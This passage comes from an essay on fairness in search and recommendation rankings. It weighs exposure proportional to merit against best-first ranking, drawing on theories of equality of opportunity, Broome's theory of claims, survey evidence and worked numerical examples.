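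Its algorithm estimates how much each match would raise the chance that a user stays. When someone opens the app, the algorithm favours candidates for whom the combined gain to both people is largest. In tests on synthetic data and data from the platform, it kept more users than methods that maximized matches or pursued fair exposure.

The dating data show that equal ratios of exposure to merit can leave some people with almost nothing. But retention is the platform's goal, and it is a poor measure of what the platform owes its users. The algorithm counts no benefit from showing a patient user who would stay without any matches, but a large benefit from showing an equally attractive user who is about to quit. That difference does not seem fair. The correlation between matches and staying also doesn't prove that more matches would make people stay, since keener users may both get more matches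 and be less likely to leave.

### What the platform controls

The natural reply is that exposure is the part of the process a ranking controls. Li and colleagues explain that fair income is hard to achieve because the system sets exposure directly, while income only follows from it. A ranking can't remove an employer's prejudice or make a diner hungry. Exposure is also a precondition for the rest of the process, because an employer can't choose an applicant they haven't noticed.

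There is good evidence that getting noticed matters. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* reports a field experiment in an online labour market, in which some employers received recommendations of workers to recruit. The recommendations raised the fill rate for technical vacancies by 20%. The effect was largest for jobs likely to attract few applicants, and the experiment found no evidence that the recommended workers displaced others. Displacement is more likely in a ranked list, since one applicant can move up only if another moves down. The Expedia data also fit the idea that getting noticed matters, since position affected clicks but not bookings after a click.

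We find this reply mostly convincing for the ranking algorithm, but less so for the platform as a whole. A platform also decides when to show an item, which photographs and summaries to put beside it, and which similar items to link to. It may know from its own records that employers pass over one group of applicants more often than their qualifications would explain. If it does, having distributed exposure correctly doesn't settle the matter. But giving the group extra exposure to make up for biased employers would take exposure from applicants who did nothing wrong, and might achieve little if employers kept skipping the group.

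So exposure seems to be an opportunity, in the limited sense of a chance to be considered. The strength of people's claim to that chance depends on what it can lead to. *Fair ranking* suggests that theories about the just distribution of essential goods may suit hiring and university admissions but not online shopping, where a single sale is unlikely to change anyone's life. That seems right for a single sale, but the same review warns that a lack of early exposure can threaten the survival of small providers. For someone whose living depends on a marketplace, a year of low rankings could matter as much as losing a job.

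## What equality of opportunity requires of a ranking

The next assumption in the argument for proportional exposure is that opportunities should go by merit, as equality of opportunity requires. Equality of opportunity allows unequal jobs, incomes or honours, as long as the wrong factors did not decide who got them. Most people accept this idea but disagree about which factors are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders the versions roughly from formal to substantive. Under formal versions, only a few obstacles are unfair, such as legal bars and discrimination. Under substantive versions, it is also unfair if poverty or bad schooling kept someone from becoming a strong candidate.

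*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates part of this disagreement with four people. Two are women, Alice with 5 years of education and Anna with 3, and two are men, Bob with 5 and Ben with 7. Suppose a hiring site has to rank all four for the same job, and education is the only qualification that counts.

### Four versions of the doctrine

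Under formal equality of opportunity, positions are open to everyone and go to the best qualified. Ben should therefore come first and Anna last, and a coin toss should decide the order of Alice and Bob. Gender must play no part, and it does not matter why the women have less education than the men.

The easiest way to follow this doctrine is to hide gender from the system, but hiding information can backfire. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of "Ban the Box", an American campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records when they first screen applicants. Field studies found that employers who could not see individual records guessed from group membership, which hurt young black men with clean records and helped white applicants with convictions.

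The legal theorist Joseph Fishkin proposed a stricter version, which he calls formal-plus. It requires that the test of merit itself does not favour the privileged. As Arif Khan and colleagues explain, scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, overstate how well students will do at college if they can afford a lot of preparation, and understate it if they cannot. Fishkin would give bonus points to people whose future performance the test predictably underestimates. If women with 5 years of education turned out to do the job as well as men with 6, the site should credit each woman with an extra year, which would put Alice above Bob. The extra year would correct a measurement error rather than make up for skills the women lack.

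Luck egalitarians hold that only people's own responsible choices should affect their prospects, which rules out the influence of natural talent as well as social background. The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a procedure that compares each person only with others in the same circumstances and measures effort by rank within that group. Alice has the most education among the women and Ben has the most among the men, so they should share the top two places. Bob drops below Alice although they have the same number of years of schooling. A site could do this by ranking each group separately and taking a set number from each list, as Zehlike and colleagues suggest. But luck egalitarians usually care about how people's lives go overall, so they could accept unequal chances at one job if other advantages made up for them.

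John Rawls's version, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever social class they come from. This is hard to apply to a ranking because nobody can observe native talent separately from the effects of upbringing, and employers need skills that applicants already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tall, well-coordinated athlete who has never practised basketball and so is not well qualified for the team.

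Zehlike and colleagues count a ranking method as Rawlsian if it estimates what people's qualifications would have been if equally talented people had equal prospects. One such method, CIF-Rank, starts from a diagram of causes and effects. A moving company using it might, for example, allow gender to affect applicants' scores through their performance on a weight-lifting test, but remove any effect of race. For the four applicants, the result depends on how many years of education the women lost because of unequal treatment. If they lost two years each, Alice would otherwise have had 7 years and Anna 5, and the ranking would match the luck-egalitarian one.

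The table shows each applicant's exposure if the site puts the best first, using each doctrine's idea of who is best and the standard position weights:

| Doctrine | Ben (7) | Alice (5) | Bob (5) | Anna (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.000 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.431 |
| Formal-plus, if the test undervalues women by one year | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 |
| Luck-egalitarian, or Rawlsian if each woman lost two years | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

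The doctrines differ on who should be near the top, but none of them specifies how much more attention the top should get than the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about jobs, where selecting the best-qualified applicants does not determine which positions should exist or how well each should pay.

### Why merit counts

To see whether the doctrine has anything to offer on the size of the gaps, it helps to ask why merit should count in the first place. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Equality of Opportunity*, starts from someone who objects to having less than others. An adequate answer, he argues, has to establish three things:

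1. Institutional justification: there is good reason to have an institution that produces inequalities of this kind.
2. Procedural fairness: the process that gave others the advantage was fair.
3. Substantive opportunity: nobody did wrong in leaving the person without the qualifications or other means to do better.

On this account, merit counts because some positions do more good when able people fill them, and that benefit is the reason for having the positions. Talented people do not inherently deserve better positions. An institution that fills these positions on some basis other than ability undermines its own justification. If a role carries privileges but needs no special skill, there is no relevant idea of merit, and Scanlon suggests that fairness might require a lottery.

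Suppose the applicant in fourth place complains that she gets less than half the attention of the applicant in first. The site can reply that employers have limited time and that the purpose of the order is to help them find suitable people. Procedural fairness then supports whichever order helps employers most, and the swap argument for the Probability Ranking Principle shows that this order runs from most to least suitable. A lottery that sometimes puts a weaker applicant on top therefore seems to depart from merit.

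Institutional justification leads to a different conclusion when applicants are nearly equal. For the six software engineers, a random order would be only 0.78% less useful to employers than sorting by relevance. Sorting therefore provides almost none of the benefit that is supposed to justify giving one applicant 1.000 units of exposure and another 0.356, so the case is close to Scanlon's role that needs no special skill. The political theorist Lesley Jacobs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also wants to limit how much anyone can win or lose in a single competition. Both ideas count against a steep drop in exposure between near-equals, but they don't imply that exposure should be proportional to relevance, because equal shares would also reduce the drop.

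Scanlon also raises a problem that every ranking faces when candidates are equally qualified. Suppose all those chosen are friends of people in power. The choice serves the purpose of the positions as well as any other, yet it seems objectionable. Scanlon thinks there may be a separate claim to fair treatment that efficiency does not explain. Similarly, a site that always put Bob above an equally qualified Alice would be no less useful, but Alice would have a good reason to complain.

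### Exposure may depend on merit but not on group

Heidari and colleagues give a precise condition that captures Alice's complaint. They divide the influences on a person's prospects into two kinds. Circumstance covers everything for which society should not hold the person accountable, such as sex or family background. Effort covers everything for which it should, which may include talent as well as hard work. They take no side on what belongs where, and leave that to experts in each field and the people with a stake in the decision. Their Rawlsian condition is that among people with the same effort, the distribution of outcomes must be the same whatever their circumstances:

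F(outcome | circumstance c, effort e) = F(outcome | circumstance c′, effort e), for every c, c′ and e

Here F is the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. To apply the condition to a ranking, put exposure in place of the outcome, merit in place of effort and group in place of circumstance:

F(exposure | group A, merit m) = F(exposure | group B, merit m), for every level of merit m

The name "Rawlsian" fits only if circumstances have not already shaped merit, as Heidari and colleagues note. If merit means people's current qualifications, the same equation expresses formal equality of opportunity.

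Any rule that sets exposure by merit alone meets this condition. If exposure = f(merit), where f is any function, two applicants with equal merit get equal exposure, whichever groups they belong to. The function could be merit multiplied by a constant, which is the proportional rule, or the square of merit. It could also be the position weight that an item of that merit gets in a list sorted best first, with ties broken at random. Equal exposure for everyone and ranking the worst first also meet the condition. Formal equality of opportunity favours the best qualified, so it excludes those last two rules but allows best-first ranking.

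(An applicant's exposure also depends on who else is in the pool, so this result holds within one pool, or across pools that are equally competitive for both groups. If women mostly applied for jobs with stronger competition, they would tend to get less exposure than equally good men under best-first ranking and proportional exposure alike.)

Someone might reply that this leaves out what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues do include it. In their full model, the outcome to equalise is a person's advantage, which is what the person actually gets minus what he or she should get on the basis of effort. Suppose, then, that we build the proportional rule into the model by defining the exposure that each applicant should get as a share in proportion to merit:

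advantage = actual exposure − proportional share

The condition still compares only people of equal merit, who have the same proportional share within a pool. Subtracting that share from each person's exposure therefore neither creates nor removes a difference between groups. A ranking passes if the best man and an equally good woman each get 0.4 units more than their share, while the weakest man and an equally weak woman each get 0.2 units less. Under this condition, a ranking's departures from desert cannot favour one group, but the ranking need not give anyone what they deserve.

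The group form of the proportional rule can violate equality of opportunity in cases where best-first ranking satisfies it. In the earlier example with four items, the group rule gave one of two equally relevant items more exposure than the other. Sorting the items by relevance and breaking the tie at random would have given both the same exposure on average.

The condition does not apply to the six software engineers, because no man has the same relevance as any woman. The complaint about that list is that very small differences in merit produce large differences in exposure. This concerns the shape of f, so it needs a separate argument about whether shares of exposure should be proportional to relevance.

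### How researchers came to link the rule to equal opportunity

Biega and colleagues based their rule on equity and distributive justice, not on equality of opportunity. They contrasted their "equity" with the "equality" they saw in Singh and Joachims's work. They also conceded, in agreement with the result above, that ranking by relevance already satisfies meritocratic fairness, under which a less qualified candidate is almost never preferred to a better one. But they argued that rankings need a stronger concept of fairness if they are to be a means of distributive justice.

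Singh and Joachims come closer to linking proportional exposure to equality of opportunity. They titled a 2017 workshop paper *Equality of Opportunity in Rankings* and listed "equal opportunity" as a keyword on their 2018 paper. But in the 2018 paper they do not derive proportional exposure from the philosophical doctrine, and it is only one of the constraints they offer. They use "equal opportunity principle" there to mean equalized odds, a statistical test of classifiers, so the keyword may not refer to the philosophers' idea.

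Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) explicitly link equal opportunity to proportional exposure in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*. They write that someone who aims at equal opportunity, and who thinks that similar items deserve the same attention, "might" make exposure proportional to worthiness. The hedge is warranted, because any rule that sets exposure as a function of merit alone gives items of equal worth equal attention. Proportionality also specifies how exposure should differ between items of unequal worth, and the paper does not explain why equal treatment of similar items would lead to it.

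Zehlike and colleagues classify the proportional rule of Biega and colleagues, along with both of Singh and Joachims's relevance-based constraints, as formal equality of opportunity because these rules distribute visibility by merit. That seems correct, but best-first ranking also distributes visibility by merit, so it belongs in the same category. It fits their description of formal equality better than the other rules do, since they describe a fair competition as one in which "the most qualified candidate wins".

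### The statistical criterion called "equal opportunity"

In machine learning, "equal opportunity" often means something narrower. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. It requires equal true positive rates, meaning that qualified people in each group have the same chance of a yes:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

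Under equality of opportunity, if a lender approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan, it must also approve 80% of the women who would repay. The criterion doesn't apply to people who would not repay. Equalized odds, the stricter test that Singh and Joachims mention, also requires that people who would not repay have the same chance of approval in each group.

We can adapt Hardt's criterion to rankings by replacing selection with exposure. A given employer either finds an applicant relevant or does not, so the question is how much exposure, on average, an applicant gets to the employers who would find that applicant relevant. For a group, this works out as

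sum of exposure(i) × relevance(i) / sum of relevance(i)

which is the group's mean clicks divided by its mean relevance in the click model described earlier. So the disparate impact constraint of Singh and Joachims is Hardt's criterion applied to exposure. When the site sorts the six applicants, the figure is 0.712 for the men and 0.392 for the women, a clear failure. The lottery that makes the groups' exposure proportional to relevance comes close to passing, with 0.562 and 0.542.

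The sorted list passes the condition of Heidari and colleagues but fails Hardt's criterion because the two tests measured merit differently. In the test of Heidari and colleagues' condition, merit was the share of all employers who would find an applicant relevant, so a score of 0.78 outranked 0.77. Under Hardt's criterion, merit is a yes or no for each employer. A woman and a man whom an employer would both find relevant therefore deserve equal exposure to that employer, but the sorted list gives the woman less. Heidari and colleagues show that equalized odds is a special case of their own condition, in which everyone with the same true label, such as "would repay", counts as equally deserving. They warn that this assumption can be wrong because past injustice may have affected the labels.

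Arif Khan and colleagues interpret Hardt's criterion as a form of Fishkin's formal-plus, since a test that misses more of the qualified people in one group seems to favour the other. But the six applicants show that the two can come apart. Their relevance scores are correct by assumption, so Fishkin would have no reason to award bonus points, yet the sorted list still fails Hardt's criterion. (Equal-Opportunity Ranking, a method for scores that are noisier for one group than for another, is a different proposal with a similar name.)

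### Trusting the scores or trusting that the groups are equal

A hiring site sees test results and work histories, and has to infer ability from them. Zehlike and colleagues describe a framework by Friedler and colleagues that separates three things: what people are really like, what anyone can measure about them, and the decision that follows. Nobody can directly check how well the measurements match what people are really like, so anyone who designs a fair system has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two extremes:

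- "What you see is what you get": the measurements are close to the truth, with at most a small error.
- "We are all equal": the groups are really the same, so any difference between their scores comes from biased measurement.

In 2015, the mean score on the maths section of the SAT was 534 for white students, 457 for Latino students and 428 for black students. A college that assumes the scores are accurate can treat these gaps as real differences in preparation. If it instead assumes that the groups are equal in what the test is meant to measure, it must attribute the gaps to distortion by the test.

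Proportional exposure generally fits the assumption that the scores can be trusted, since it gives less exposure to a group with lower measured relevance. Demographic parity of exposure fits the assumption that the groups are equal, and Zehlike and colleagues classify it as luck-egalitarian. Heidari and colleagues reach a similar result for classifiers, where their condition requires equal rates of good outcomes for each group if everyone is equally deserving. The choice between the two assumptions therefore matters most when the groups' scores are far apart.

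The assumption that groups are equal covers two situations, however. A test may underestimate what people can already do, or it may correctly record that bad schools have left them with fewer skills. Zehlike and colleagues mention both "biased school systems and IQ tests" when they explain the assumption. Correcting an inaccurate test helps employers as well as applicants, because it helps employers find better workers. If the test is accurate, raising the scores of people from bad schools may still be fair to them, but employers will hire less skilled workers as a result.

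The choice also seems to be partly a matter of evidence. A college can check whether black and white students with the same SAT score later get similar grades, although the grades may be biased too. Several of the methods that Zehlike and colleagues review let the platform set a parameter anywhere between the two extremes.

### Does formal equality ratify earlier disadvantage?

The best-known objection to formal equality of opportunity comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined a society that gives great prestige to a class of warriors. The warriors once came only from wealthy families, but after a reform anyone may compete, and the strongest win. The winners still all come from wealthy families, because everyone else is too undernourished to be strong. The contest is open and strength is a relevant qualification, yet poor people have no realistic chance. A job ranking could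 have the same problem if an expensive education raises candidates' relevance scores and therefore their exposure.

A society's need for strong warriors is a good reason to reject poor candidates who are weaker, but it does not show that they had a fair chance. Scanlon distinguishes procedural fairness from substantive opportunity. The selectors may have done nothing wrong, but the resulting inequality is still unjust if society failed to feed the poor. As Scanlon reads Rawls, the distinctive demands of fair equality of opportunity concern early childhood and basic education, and a hiring site can do little about either. The site could therefore rank candidates fairly and still be unable to claim that its ranking makes the outcome just.

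Some philosophers think this is too lenient on selectors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can hold that choosing the best qualified is appropriate only when everyone has had a relevantly equal chance to become qualified. On that view, the premise that opportunities should be allocated by merit does not apply in most real job markets, so neither best-first ranking nor proportional exposure can rely on it there.

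Another reply, from Scanlon, is that formal equality allows more than people think. Since merit depends on the purpose of a position, a medical school that needs to supply rural doctors may prefer applicants who will work in the countryside. Affirmative action can be legitimate on similar grounds. People's beliefs about who can do a job depend on whom they have seen doing it, so placing qualified members of excluded groups in visible positions can reduce discrimination. A hiring site might likewise move qualified women up a list for engineering jobs. Scanlon's argument supports this only temporarily, and only if it reduces discrimination. He also notes limits on how much anything besides skill should count in choosing brain surgeons.

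Finally, some people reject the demand for substantive opportunity. Friedrich Hayek saw no more reason to object to advantages from family wealth than to those from inherited talent, and Robert Nozick thought that free choices by people with property rights could justify the resulting inequalities. But James Buchanan, an economist also usually considered a libertarian, argued that when there is only "one game in town", everyone must have a fair chance to play. His argument would be especially strong against a hiring site so dominant that applicants could not realistically find work without it.

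Williams's objection applies to both best-first ranking and proportional exposure, since both reward whatever advantages went into the scores. But best-first ranking can add more inequality, because it can turn a small gap in relevance into a large gap in exposure, while proportional exposure does not. The added gap can then grow, because an applicant who gets more attention may get a job, and the experience from that job raises the applicant's relevance in the next search. Concern about inherited advantage is therefore a reason to prefer proportional exposure to best-first ranking, but it is an even stronger reason to prefer equal exposure for both groups.

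## Sharing attention in proportion to merit or ranking the best first

The third premise in the argument for proportional exposure is that an item with twice the merit should get twice the exposure. Equality of opportunity doesn't settle how much more exposure better items should get, so anyone who prefers this rule to best-first ranking needs another reason for that exact ratio.

### Proportion in philosophy and psychology

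In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that in a just distribution, the ratio between two people's shares equals the ratio between their merits. He thought people accepted this principle and disagreed only about what counted as merit, with oligarchs choosing wealth and aristocrats choosing virtue. But in the *Politics* he applied a best-first rule to flutes, arguing that the best ones should go to the best flute players. Flutes resemble places in a ranking because some are better than others and they can't be divided.

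Proportional division is most natural when claims and shares come in the same units. If a bankrupt firm owes one creditor $200 and another $100, and has $150 left, it can pay each of them half of what it owes them. Relevance and attention have no common unit, so no amount of attention would count as meeting an applicant's claim in full.

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams made proportion the basis of equity theory, in papers published in 1963 and 1965. According to Adams, workers compare what they get out of a job and what they put into it with the same two things for somebody else, and feel fairly treated if

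outcomes of A / inputs of A = outcomes of B / inputs of B

If people's ratios of gain to contribution differ, even the person who gets too much feels uneasy. Elaine Walster and colleagues replaced this ratio formula in the 1970s because it fails for negative numbers. Someone who contributes 5 and loses 10 has a ratio of −2, and so does someone who does 5 units of harm and gains 10. Under the formula, equal ratios make this fair, but hardly anyone would call it that.

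Biega and colleagues rely on equity theory when they name their rule equity of attention, but the theory gives the rule fairly weak support. It predicts when people will feel badly treated, which can happen even in a fair system. Its inputs are also things like effort and contribution, whereas an applicant who works as hard as before can become less relevant because employers' needs have changed.

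### Small differences in merit, large differences in attention

A more practical argument is that sorting gives people of nearly equal relevance very different exposure, as with the six applicants. In a starker example from 2019, Singh and Joachims imagine five men with a relevance of 0.89 and five women with 0.88. With the standard position weights, the women get 46% less exposure despite being about 1% less relevant.

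The gap can be wider when a site shows only one item. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that promotes new albums on its front page using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the response. The algorithm soon finds the album with the highest click rate and keeps showing it, even if others are almost as good. Wang and colleagues warn that this could drive deserving artists out of business.

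Like Scanlon's point about near-equals, these examples count against strict best-first ranking but don't support the proportional rule in particular. Exposure proportional to the square of merit, for instance, would also give near-equals similar exposure.

### Broome's theory of claims

In "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, not merely if giving it to them would have the best overall result. Broome argues that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh fairness.

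Some goods, such as a kidney for transplant, are indivisible. For these, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have proportionately better chances. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) explain the reasoning in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. If two patients with equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that a patient whose claim is very slightly weaker should have no chance. Broome considers a chance at the kidney a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim to it.

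Broome's theory seems to fit rankings better than it fits the allocation of kidneys. A patient who loses a lottery for a kidney has had only a chance of getting one, whereas an applicant who appears in thousands of searches gets actual exposure from the lottery, in close to the intended proportion.

Broome's principle of proportion applies to claims, and it is unclear whether relevance gives an applicant a claim. Jain and colleagues say that merit can be the basis of a claim, along with need and desert, and that the best candidate for a job may gain a stronger claim once there is a vacancy. But on Scanlon's account of merit, ability counts because of the good that able people do in a position. An applicant's higher relevance would then be a reason to help employers by showing that applicant first, and Broome's principle doesn't apply to reasons of that kind. So the principle supports the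 third premise only for people who think the site owes attention to relevant applicants for their own sake.

Even then, the case for exact proportion is incomplete. Jain and colleagues turn Broome's view into two conditions on the weights in a lottery:

1. If one person's claim is stronger than another's, that person's weight must be larger.
2. Anyone with a claim above zero must have a weight above zero.

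Weights proportional to claims, the example Jain and colleagues use, satisfy both conditions. So do weights proportional to the squares of claims.

A lottery with proportional weights can also fail to produce proportional chances when there are several places. Suppose three people have claims of 5, 3 and 2, and a site draws two of them for interviews, one at a time, weighting each draw by the claims of those not yet drawn. Exactly proportional chances would be 100%, 60% and 40%. The lottery gives them 84%, 68% and 49%, because the person with the strongest claim can win only once.

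### Which division the public prefers

For *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants read about two people who had each applied for a $50,000 loan from a lender with only $50,000 to lend. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates and rated the fairness of three decisions on a scale from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates.

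Participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for all four pairs. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better payer when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. For the two pairs with the largest gaps (90% and 10%, and 100% and 20%), the study found no significant difference between the proportional split and giving everything to the better payer.

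In a second study, 1,800 new participants also learned the race of the two applicants, one black and one white. Participants preferred the proportional split to giving everything to the better payer for every pair, and to the equal split for every pair except 55% and 50%. With the two largest gaps, they preferred giving everything to the better payer over an equal split, but only if the better payer was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

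The results are decent evidence that many Americans dislike winner-takes-all divisions between people who are close in merit. They are weaker evidence that people favor exactly proportional divisions, because participants chose among only three options, and the proportional split always lay between the other two, so it may have appealed to them as a compromise. Money is also easy to divide, and participants didn't have to consider a third party like the searcher, who gets a worse result when a ranking puts a weaker item on top.

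The split can depend heavily on how "proportion" is defined. Saxena and colleagues used a simplified version of a definition by Liu and colleagues. The original would divide the money in proportion to how often each applicant repays when the other does not. If the repayment rates are 90% and 10%, the first applicant repays alone 81% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so the money would be split 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

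| Repayment rates | Split in the survey | Split under the original definition |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | $27,500 and $22,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | $38,889 and $11,111 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | $49,390 and $610 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | $50,000 and $0 |

### The cost to searchers

People use a ranking to find something good, and putting the best first helps them do that. It also fits the common idea that the most qualified candidate should win. Proportional exposure regularly puts a weaker candidate on top, and an employer who searches then gets a worse list.

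The size of this cost depends on how far apart the candidates are. Suppose a site shows one candidate at a time, with probabilities in proportion to relevance. The chance that a searcher finds the candidate relevant is then

sum of relevance(i)² / sum of relevance(i)

If two candidates with relevances of 0.80 and 0.79 are each shown in proportion to their relevance, the average relevance shown is 0.795, or 0.6% less than always showing the better one. For relevances of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.75, which is 17% less.

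A defender of proportional exposure can reply that a turn at the top only gets an applicant considered, not hired. This is persuasive when the applicants are nearly equal, but much less so for the second pair, where most employers who saw the weaker applicant would have wasted their time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker raised a similar objection to Broome's lotteries. He compared a patient who would die without a medicine with one who would only lose a finger, and argued that it would be very unfair if the second patient won a lottery for it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. The strongest claimants get the good automatically, the weakest get nothing, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw. For example, if 400 people apply for 100 interviews, the top 50 could get interviews automatically while the next 100 draw lots for the other 50.

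In their simulations, a partial lottery of this kind lowered the expected usefulness of the selection by less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every selection rate they tried. They also measured the share of people rejected by every decision-maker, a concern in hiring because more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software. When claims followed a bell curve and a quarter of applicants succeeded, accepting a 2% loss of usefulness cut this share by more than 20%, provided there were more than two decision-makers.

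They then tried the idea on Swiss records from 2003 of 78,294 people who had received no help in finding work. The task was to pick the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. When they always picked the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered this by only about 0.8 percentage points.

A ranking could work the same way, with clearly better items always first and nearly tied items taking turns. This would remove most of what is objectionable about best-first ranking while making results only slightly worse for searchers. But exposure would not be proportional to relevance, because each item's share would depend on which items the platform counts as nearly tied.

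### Choosing a merit function

Best-first ranking uses only the order of the scores, as does a purely ordinal definition of fairness. The proportional rule also requires the ratios between scores to be meaningful. Under this rule, two items with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 should get exposure in the ratio 1.5 to 1 if merit is the score itself, 2.25 to 1 if it is the square of the score, and 1.22 to 1 if it is the square root, even though all three definitions of merit put the same item first.

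The merit function turns a score into merit. Singh and Joachims mention the score, its square and its square root as possible choices "depending on the application". Wang and colleagues call the merit function a "design choice", and point out that an infinitely steep one gives the ordinary bandit algorithm, which always shows the best option. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) also leaves the merit function for the user to supply. None of these papers derives the right function from a theory of fairness.

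The way merit is calculated from the score also affects whether exact proportion is possible. In a list of two items with the standard weights, the first place has 61% of the exposure, so neither item can receive more than that. If the items score 0.9 and 0.6, a site can give the higher-scoring one the 60% it is due under the plain proportional rule, but not the 69% it would be due if merit were the square of the score. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) describes a similar limit for systems that pick several options at once, where one option's merit can be so high that its required probability of being picked exceeds 1.

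Star ratings make the problem worse because their zero point is arbitrary. In *Analyzing 'Near Me' Services*, Banerjee, Patro and colleagues (2020) collected search results for restaurants and hotels around hundreds of locations in New York and San Francisco. They used each business's mean rating as its relevance, and found that many top-rated businesses got less exposure than their ratings warranted. On Yelp in New York, restaurants' ratings ran from 1.5 to 5 stars. Exposure proportional to these ratings would give the lowest-rated restaurant 30% as much as the highest-rated. But if one star is the lowest possible rating, it arguably means no merit, and the lowest-rated restaurant should then get only 12.5% as much.

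Relevance has a more natural zero. If 90% of employers would find one applicant relevant and 60% would find another relevant, the first suits one and a half times as many employers. Measured by odds, however, the first is six times as good, because the odds that an employer finds the applicants relevant are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. A true zero makes the ratio of the percentages meaningful, but it doesn't show that fairness requires exposure to match that ratio.

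In bankruptcy, only plain proportion ensures that creditors neither gain nor lose by splitting a debt. A creditor who splits a debt of $200 into two debts of $100 still gets the same total. Sharing the money in proportion to the squares of the debts would give that creditor less, and using square roots would give them more. This is a good reason to prefer plain proportion when claims add up as debts do. Relevance scores usually don't add up this way, so a seller can gain exposure by listing the same product twice.

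In a related objection to Broome, the philosophers Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that nobody can calculate how strong people's claims are. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating resources involves uncertain measurements. That is true, but a rule based on ratios requires measuring how much better one person is than another, while a rule based on order requires only knowing who is better. Someone may be confident that Alice is better than Bob but have no idea whether she is 10% better or twice as good.

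### When weak items outnumber strong ones

Suppose ten items have a relevance of 0.9 and a thousand have a relevance of 0.02. The strong items' relevances add up to 9 and the weak items' to 20, so under the proportional rule the weak items get 20/29 of the exposure, or 69%. If the site shows one item at a time, the chance that a searcher sees something relevant falls from 90% when the best items are ranked first to 29% under the proportional rule.

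Each weak item gets one forty-fifth as much exposure as a strong one, but there are so many weak items that their combined share is large. If there were ten thousand of them instead of a thousand, together they would get 96% of the exposure, even though the strong items would be as good as before. A marketplace that followed the rule would also reward anyone who flooded it with poor listings.

The inequality that Singh and Joachims use in place of exact proportion doesn't help, because it limits only the better items' exposure. In this example, the weak items must still get at least 69%. The merit function, on the other hand, makes an enormous difference:

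| Exposure proportional to | Share of an item at 0.9 against one at 0.6 | Share of the thousand weak items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal shares) | 50% | 99% |
| Square root of relevance | 55% | 94% |
| Relevance | 60% | 69% |
| Square of relevance | 69% | 5% |
| Tenth power of relevance | 98% | almost 0% |
| Best first | 100% | 0% |

A site could avoid this problem by leaving out items with very low relevance before it applies the rule. Most sites already do something similar, and it works in the example. But a cut-off treats near-equals very differently if one falls just above it and the other just below, which is the complaint that motivated the proportional rule. The site can avoid the jump by counting merit from the cut-off upwards, so that an item just above it gets almost nothing, but this is again a choice of merit function. With a cut-off of 0.3, the items at 0.9 and 0.6 would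 have merits of 0.6 and 0.3, and the first would be due twice as much exposure as the second.

### When proportion harms searchers and increases inequality

The usual defence of proportional exposure assumes that it takes something from searchers in order to share attention more fairly among items. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, show that it can make searchers worse off and exposure less equal at the same time. A small version of their example has three listeners, three songs and room to recommend one song:

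| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to listener 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value to listener 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value to listener 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Best-first ranking plays each listener their favourite song, which is different for each of them. Every listener gets a value of 1, and each song gets one unit of exposure. But song C has twice the total value of either A or B, so the proportional rule gives it 1.5 units and A and B 0.75 each. The site then has to play C to listeners 1 and 2 a quarter of the time, which lowers their value to 0.875. In larger versions of the example, the listeners' total loss approaches one sixth.

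Applying the rule to each listener separately would be worse. Listeners 1 and 2 would then hear C a third of the time, and C would get 1.67 units. One reason to apply it this way would be to stop a site from making up for missing exposure in the wrong searches.

Someone who believes in merit can answer that C has wider appeal, so it deserves more exposure than A and B. That answer is consistent, but giving C more exposure doesn't help any listener and leaves less for two songs that somebody likes better. This seems hard to call fair unless C's wide appeal gives its maker a claim in Broome's sense.

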